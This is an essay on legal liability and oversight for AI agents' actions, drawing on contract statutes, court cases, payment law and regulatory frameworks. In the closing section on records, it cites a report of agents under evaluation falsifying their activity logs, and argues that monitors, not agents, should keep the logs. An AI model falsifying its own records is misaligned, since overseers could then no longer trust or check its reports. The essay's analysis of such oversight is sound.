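The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under section 14, reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form one, as when a shopper orders from a website.

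According to the Act's official comments, the user is responsible for the program's results because the program is a tool with no will of its own. The drafters foresaw that AI programs might learn from experience and change their own instructions, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Unlike the Australian judges in *Pintarich*, who looked for a conclusion in an official's mind, a US court applying section 14 would not need to find that the user had reached one.

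Ordinary contract law still determines what counts as an offer or an acceptance, so Section 14 does not turn every output into a commitment. If a user asks an agent to suggest three good tents, the list it returns is only information, but if the agent submits an order and the shop's system accepts, there is a contract. The agent may need only one more tool call to place that order.

The Act's rule on errors gives individuals some protection. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website can undo the order if the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's program. It does not clearly cover an error by the individual's own agent, which would probably fall under the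 general law of mistake.

### The UN's rule for unexpected actions

In July 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Like section 14, it prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because no human reviewed what a system did. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that it avoided the word "decision" because it might imply that systems have an independent will. It used "action" instead, a term that covers offers, acceptances and even the rejection of an insurance claim.

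An automated rejection of that kind could be both the insurer's own action under the model law and a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The two laws do not conflict, because the model law leaves data protection rules in place. The model law also prevents a company from using automation as an excuse for breaking other laws.

The parties can agree in advance how to attribute a system's actions, for instance through the rules of a trading platform. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. UNCITRAL tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not know about the system's individual steps, and cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

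Surprise can still affect whether the other side may rely on the action. Under article 8, which countries may leave out, the other side cannot do so if two conditions are met:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

A shop should probably notice the mistake if an agent orders 2,400 vacuum cleaner bags for a small flat, but it has little reason to suspect one if the agent orders 24. The user therefore bears the risk of most ordinary mistakes, and article 8 mainly helps with orders that would look wrong to the other party.

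UNCITRAL also considered a rule for establishing what a user intended or knew when a system acted alone. One suggestion was to look at how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. UNCITRAL left the question to judges, and a court in Singapore had already faced it.

### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on cryptocurrency trades between programs. Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices. Quoine's system then automatically closed other customers' positions, buying the cryptocurrency ether at whatever price was available.

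The only price left was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate, which B2C2's program offered as a fallback when it lacked market data. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms made completed trades irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would knowingly pay such a price. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority held that because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. It asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades, the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken person would accept the price. The programmer had chosen the price as a precaution, not to exploit a mistake, and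 B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test seems easier to apply to a language model. B2C2's programmer had typed in the fallback price, but nobody writes down in advance what an AI agent will offer for a particular tent, so the programmer may have known nothing that would help a court.

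### Wrong advice from an airline's chatbot

Air Canada had to compensate a customer misled by its chatbot, even though the chatbot only gave information and did not make binding offers as B2C2's software did. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

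Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the information accurate, and that customers did not have to check one page of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

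The tribunal ruled for Moffatt because he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's careless advice and lost money. It did not rule that the chatbot had changed the airline's policy or granted the discount. A company can therefore owe compensation for information its program gives, even if the program never committed the company to anything. This reasoning limits what a company gains by calling its agent's output mere advice, though the ruling does not bind other courts.

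### Twenty-four filters

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a replacement filter for an air purifier and spend no more than $40. The agent finds filters at $20 each, overlooks that the shop sells them only in cases of 24, and orders a case for $480. It pays with the user's saved card. The user learns of the order from the shop's confirmation email.

In the US, section 14 would probably make this a valid contract. The shop received a normal order from a real customer's account and could not see the $40 limit. The user could plead mistake, but courts rarely undo a contract for one side's mistake unless the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The user would have a stronger argument if the listing had hidden the size of the case.

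If a human assistant had broken the same limit, the employer would be responsible only if the assistant had real authority or the employer had led the shop to believe the assistant did. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, regards programs as instruments of their users, not as agents in this legal sense. An instrument has no authority that it could exceed, so the user may get less protection than the employer would. The difference is probably small here, because the order came through the user's own account and the shop had no sign that anyone else was involved.

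### Was the payment authorised?

The user might instead ask the bank for the money back. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if it is by another person who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. A debit card payment generally does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card details to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Someone who lends a friend a card therefore has to pay if the friend overspends.

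Software is not a "person" under these rules, so the bank could argue that the user made the payment. If a court treated the agent's provider as the person who paid, the bank could respond that the user had supplied the card. Either way, the $480 payment was probably authorised. The user also could not easily dispute it as a billing error, since the shop delivered what the order specified.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive puts more weight on consent. A payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it in the form arranged with the bank, and the bank has to prove this. A record that someone used the card may not be enough. For many online payments, banks must also have the customer confirm the amount and the recipient, for example with a fingerprint. A user who confirmed €480 without reading the screen would struggle to dispute it. If the payment was exempted from this check,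 the user could argue that they consented to only €40, though the bank would reply that it had never seen the €40 limit.

The directive also allows a refund of an authorised payment made through a shop if the customer did not agree to an exact amount and was charged more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. The customer has eight weeks to ask. An instruction to spend "no more than €40" gives no exact amount, so this rule might help the user. But a court could also find that the agent's order fixed the amount at €480.

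Even a successful claim against the bank would not cancel the purchase, and the shop could still demand the price. In the EU the user has a simpler remedy, because consumers can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason:

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order bind the user? | Probably | Probably, depending on national contract law |
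| Was the payment authorised? | Probably | Probably, if the user confirmed the amount; otherwise arguable |
| Can the user return the filters? | Mainly if the shop's policy allows it | Yes, within 14 days, usually at the user's expense |
| Who bears the loss if the goods cannot go back? | The user, unless the agent's provider has to pay | The same |

A user can exercise the right to withdraw without settling who decided on the purchase, but the right excludes fresh food, made-to-order goods, and flights or concert tickets for a particular date. A European user whose agent booked the wrong flight could therefore have much the same problem as an American user.

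The user's remaining option is to pursue the company that provides the agent, because the agent exceeded the $40 limit. The result would depend largely on that company's terms of service and on how far consumer law lets it restrict its liability. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, include software but cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, not an unwanted bill. The UN model law leaves such claims to other laws. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could use, but the institute has not yet approved them.

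### Can a user let an agent into someone else's shop?

A shop may object to an AI agent using its website. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shops on Amazon for users. Amazon alleged that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone and by refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). In March 2026, a federal court in California issued a temporary ban, holding that users' consent was not enough once Amazon had refused permission. An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, soon paused the ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

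On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the restrictions on Perplexity's assistant accessing Amazon. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls this a question of first impression, meaning no earlier ruling had settled it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

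In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a judge let applicants argue that a software supplier was the employers' agent. The rulings concern different statutes, and a program can be a user's tool under a hacking law while another law makes its supplier responsible for what the program does. The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to "access" on the evidence before it and left other claims open, including claims for civil wrongs.

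Amazon asked the full court to reconsider in August (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the appeals court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that conflicted with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proves this, the lower court may have to look again at who accessed the site. No ruling on the new complaint seems to have appeared by early December.

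Amazon now relies more on contract law. It blocked Meta's Muse that same weekend, telling users that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's choice not to take part. It also says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that passwords and payment methods stay in secure storage, where Muse cannot see them.

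A user's permission therefore probably protects an agent's provider from the federal hacking law, at least in the Ninth Circuit's western states and on facts like Perplexity's. Amazon still does not have to admit the agent. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". If the visit is legally the user's, so is any breach of those terms, and Amazon might close the user's account. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility of Amazon suing users. He also expects courts to examine what providers do to help, since the law might treat a provider that helps enough as the one acting.

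### Should the user bear the risk?

The best argument for holding users to their agents' purchases is that a shop cannot see what the user told the agent. The user also chose the agent, set its limits and benefits when it finds a bargain. If users could disown any purchase they had not foreseen, someone whose agent bought concert tickets could keep them if the resale price rose and blame the agent if it fell. Shops might respond by refusing to sell to agents or by charging more.

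However, users cannot foresee an agent's particular choices. A language model may read the same listing correctly one day and wrongly the next, and the user cannot predict which from its settings. UNCITRAL concedes that a user might not readily understand information about how a system works. The model law's drafters also had trade in mind, where businesses were mostly using automation for routine, low-risk deals or under agreed rules. A consumer who gives an agent access to a card and an email account has less expertise than those businesses and usually cannot negotiate the terms.

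This objection is weaker against the shop than against the provider. A user can foresee that an agent will sometimes make mistakes without knowing what they will be, as an employer can with a new assistant. The shop had no better chance than the user of preventing the order for 24 filters, but the provider could have tested how often the agent misreads listings and built the $40 limit into the payment system instead of relying on the model to follow it.

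The provider can also spread the cost. If an agent makes a $480 mistake once in every 500 purchases, the average cost is 96 cents per purchase. A provider handling millions of purchases can predict this and include it in the subscription price, whereas one unlucky user would have to pay the full $480. It therefore seems fairer to let the shop enforce the contract and have the provider compensate the user when the agent goes against a clear instruction.

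Such a rule would need good evidence of the instruction. Otherwise, a user who asked for "something nice for dinner" could claim that any expensive meal was an error. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses part of this problem by having users digitally sign the conditions under which an agent may buy. A signed limit of $40 would settle the dispute over the filters. It would help much less if the agent had bought one filter for $38 that did not fit the purifier, because the user and the provider could still disagree about whether the instruction was clear enough.

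## What other tests could the law use?

A spending limit signed by the user can settle a dispute over an agent's purchase without anyone having to establish who or what made the decision. Legislators and regulators in medicine, investment and health insurance have found other ways to separate advice from action, and Singapore has published one for AI agents. For all of these tests, outsiders need a way to check whether a firm passes, and a firm may be able to change the result just by rearranging its work.

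### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device, and its maker may then need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, list the four criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The software must:

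1. not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
4. enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

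The fourth criterion depends on whether the person receiving the advice could check it, whereas the GDPR's test depends on whether a reviewer had a real part in the decision. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains how the agency applies the criteria. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the maker should identify the data the software needs, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and how well it performed in tests, and show the doctor what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because the doctor probably has no time to review its reasoning.

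The time limit works well in one of the FDA's examples. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts a problem within the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it as a device, since a doctor facing an emergency is much more likely to act on the prediction without questioning it.

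The FDA has struggled more with software that gives a single answer. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it offered one specific treatment rather than a list. Covington (2026) reports that many stakeholders criticized that guidance, including some in the Senate. The guidance gave makers a reason to add a poor alternative to a good recommendation. Under the 2026 guidance, a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this change significant but "a bit confusing". According to the National Law Review, the FDA made the change without seeking public comment. The agency could presumably reverse it without a new statute.

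The test works badly when a doctor could check the advice but doesn't. A program may explain exactly why it recommends an antibiotic, and a tired doctor may prescribe the drug without reading the explanation. The program is still exempt, as it would be with a careful doctor. The FDA recognises that people rely too much on automated advice, and that urgency makes this worse. But a loan officer with 300 files a day is also short of time, even though no single file is urgent, and a regulator could not see that workload by examining the software.

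### Permission to trade without asking

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm's duties depend partly on what its client has authorised it to do. In the definitions reproduced by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, investment advice is a personal recommendation about a transaction. Executing an order means concluding a purchase or sale for the client. Portfolio management means running a client's investments at the firm's discretion, under the client's mandate. Automated advisers can fall into any of these categories depending on what they do, as Carette, De Prez and Derval (2026) explain for Belgium in *Fintech 2026*.

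ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Copy Trading* (2023), which is not binding, applies the definitions to services that automatically repeat another trader's trades in a client's account. If the firm trades without any further action by the client, it is managing a portfolio, and the client may have given the mandate just by clicking an "autocopy" button. This is so even if the client can object, as long as the trade goes ahead when they stay silent. It is also so if the client approves trades in bulk beforehand, which ESMA compares to a blank cheque. Under this test, as under the UK regulator's draft, it would not be enough that the lender's credit director approved a whole class of refusals in advance.

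| Arrangement | Likely category | Check on the client |
|---|---|---|
| The client tells an app to buy ten shares | Execution | Whether the client understands the product, and sometimes no check |
| The app recommends a fund to the client, who confirms the purchase | Advice, with execution | Whether the fund suits the client's finances, goals and knowledge |
| The app buys the fund unless the client objects within an hour | Portfolio management | The same, and whether the purchase is within the mandate |

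The firm takes on most of its responsibility for the client's interests when it starts to recommend, at the second row. The mandate adds duties to keep trades within agreed limits and to report to the client. A firm that turns a managed service into advice with a confirmation button still has to check suitability, so it gains less from the change than it might expect.

The categories fit less well when the client supplies the software. In March 2026 the trading platform eToro began letting users connect their own AI agents to live accounts, with a separate budget starting at $200 (Kirui, 2026). Even if the agent chooses every trade, the platform could argue that it only executes its client's orders, and the agent's maker could argue that it sells a general tool and doesn't manage anyone's money. If both are right, nobody has to check whether the trades suit the client. The broker Scalable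 Capital lets AI assistants monitor shares and prepare orders on a customer's instructions (Fortune, 2026). This service is easier to classify if the customer has to confirm each order.

ESMA has kept its approach and extended it in *Autotrading* (2025) to services that copy trades in crypto-assets. Critics writing for the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) see a gap between MiFID II and the AI Act and want a new directive, "MiFID III". The EU is already revising MiFID II, and in August the European Commission assumed in its *Call for advice on RIS to ESMA* (2026) that the amending law would be published by January 2027.

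A mandate test would suit the shopping agent that bought 24 filters. The company selling the agent would owe the user a duty to keep purchases within the $40 limit, much as a portfolio manager must follow a client's instructions. The test would not protect the loan applicant, who gave nobody a mandate.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

In 1992 the European Commission thought a bank could approve loans on a score alone but had to protect applicants whose score was negative. California applies a similar idea to health insurance in Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. Software may help insurers review whether treatment is medically necessary, but it may not "deny, delay or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may do so.

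The prohibition does not mention approvals. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* notes that the law also reserves determinations of medical necessity to professionals, which could arguably cover approvals too. But a patient whose insurer approves the treatment has little reason to complain that software made the decision.

California already barred individuals without the right qualifications from refusing care as unnecessary, so the new law mainly prevents insurers from arguing that this rule doesn't cover software because software is not an individual. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) describes further conditions in the version the committee considered that July. That version required the software to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and required insurers to review its performance periodically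 and leave it open to inspection.

The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. Three insurance industry associations opposed it unless legislators removed the requirement for a professional's final approval. Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, cited figures from the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them (West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025)). If so few people appeal, a right to human review after a refusal will catch very few mistakes, which is a good argument for requiring a professional's approval before an insurer refuses a claim.

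The rule works well for surgery requests. Software can approve clear cases within seconds, leaving the insurer's doctors to spend their time on doubtful ones. US credit law also singles out refusals, but it only requires an explanation. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to close an account.

A rule that treats approvals differently from refusals works badly when people compete for a fixed number of places. If 200 people apply for a job and software picks ten for interview, it has in effect refused the other 190, although each choice it made favoured someone. The rule also depends on approval being harmless. If software approves a loan that a borrower can't afford, the borrower might have been better off if a person had looked at the application.

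### How hard is it to undo?

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) links human approval to the risk of an agent's actions. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework in January as guidance, and IMDA has since revised it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to consider how serious a mistake would be and how likely it is. Seriousness depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and on whether the change is easy to reverse. For example, an agent can reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but it cannot take back an email to another company.

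The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, a list that closely matches the Spanish regulator's. It also suggests ways to keep approval meaningful. The request should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification for both approvals and rejections, so that people aren't tempted to approve because rejecting takes longer. If no supervisor is available, the agent should not act.

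A case study in the framework shows how this can work. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent to handle internal requests for technical help. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step:

| Share of requests | Examples | The agent's role |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
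| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnoses the fault, but an engineer must approve the repair |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | None |

This seems a sensible use of engineers' time, and nobody has to say which step was the decision. But the first row shows a weakness. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in a moment, but if the agent gave it to the wrong person, that person may already have copied the files.

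A loan refusal raises the same difficulty. The lender can reverse it a week later, but the applicant may already have lost the flat they wanted to buy. Reversibility alone would therefore be a poor test if the organisation considered only how easily it could undo its own step. Singapore's framework could still require human approval for the loan decision because the stakes are high. It does so for recruitment in another case study, where people keep control of shortlisting and the final selection.

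Companies that contributed to the framework support it, and IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously supervise every agent at scale. The framework imposes no legal duties, so an organisation that puts an action in the wrong category faces no penalty under it.

### What an inspector would see

| Test | Evidence an outsider could examine | How a firm might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewable reasons | The software's screens, instructions and stated purpose | Offer a ranked list in which only the first option is realistic |
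| Mandate | Client agreements and order records | Have the client confirm each trade with a click |
| Direction of the outcome | Refusal letters and records of who signed them | Have a doctor sign refusals in bulk, or cite missing paperwork instead of medical necessity |
| Reversibility and stakes | The list of actions that need approval, and the approval log | Split one large payment into several below the limit |

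The FDA's test is the easiest to check before anyone uses the product, because an inspector can read what the software shows the doctor. California's test is easier to check afterwards, because patients know when they have been refused care. But they cannot see how long the doctor spent on the decision. Cigna's hurried doctors would have provided the signature that a rule like California's requires, so California still depends on some test of meaningful human involvement for refusals.

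Singapore's framework suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are more useful because override rates easily mislead. A regulator could ask for both, and for any approvals that reviewers gave too quickly to have read the request.

### Records that the agent cannot write

Several papers from 2026 focus more on evidence of what a system did than on how to classify it. *Right to History* argues that developers have built ways to limit agents but few ways to prove afterwards what an agent did. It proposes a record that outsiders can verify and that shows whether anyone has altered it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* describes "decision journals" that record the agent's inputs, the rules it worked under, its actions, and any human approvals and corrections.

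Even an unaltered record can be incomplete. The lender's record would have to list every request its agent made to show that the agent never asked for a payslip.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that the system monitoring an agent should write the log, never the agent itself, because an agent might falsify its own record. It cites a case in July in which agents under evaluation falsified their activity logs. Each record would show who acted on an output, who could have overruled it and what happened. Every agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date. The paper mentions a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but treats the figure as rough because the survey was for a company that sells control tools.

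A firm could not easily avoid a duty to keep records by adding a token reviewer, since the duty would apply with or without one. The firm might instead claim that its software is not an agent. Legislators could prevent this by attaching the duty to the effect, such as a refused loan or a closed account, whatever kind of system produced it. US credit law already does this with the duty to explain a decision. The affected person could easily invoke such a duty, but it might not cover the email to the applicant's employer.

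Records also need to lead to someone who can put things right. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that openness about an agent's actions does not by itself give a victim a legal remedy. A remedy also requires a reliable way, with proper legal safeguards, to trace the harmful action to a specific person or company. Tracing matters more for someone who receives a fraudulent message from an unknown agent than for the loan applicant, who knows which lender refused the loan. Even an identifiable owner might be unable to pay compensation.

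### A right to have an action undone

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests deciding before an agent is deployed whether each kind of action can be reversed, paused or compensated for. The answer depends on the action's consequences, so cancelling a command does not count as reversing it if someone has already copied the data. The harder the harm is to repair, the more evidence and independent review the action would need beforehand. The paper also proposes giving each action an identifier that an affected outsider can use to challenge it. A lender could print one in its refusal letter, so that the applicant could challenge the refusal without access to the lender's systems.

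Legislators could turn this into a right to have an agent's action undone, much like the EU's right to return online purchases. The right would work well for a courier whose account an agent had wrongly closed, because the platform can reopen the account and the courier can check whether it has. The courier would still need compensation for the lost work. The right would work much less well for a mistaken sale of the last concert ticket, because undoing the sale would take the ticket from a buyer who had done nothing wrong.

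A firm could try to avoid the right by making its agent's actions final sooner, for example by deleting a closed account's data at once. The law could discourage this by requiring independent approval before any deletion and making the firm pay compensation when it cannot restore what its agent removed.
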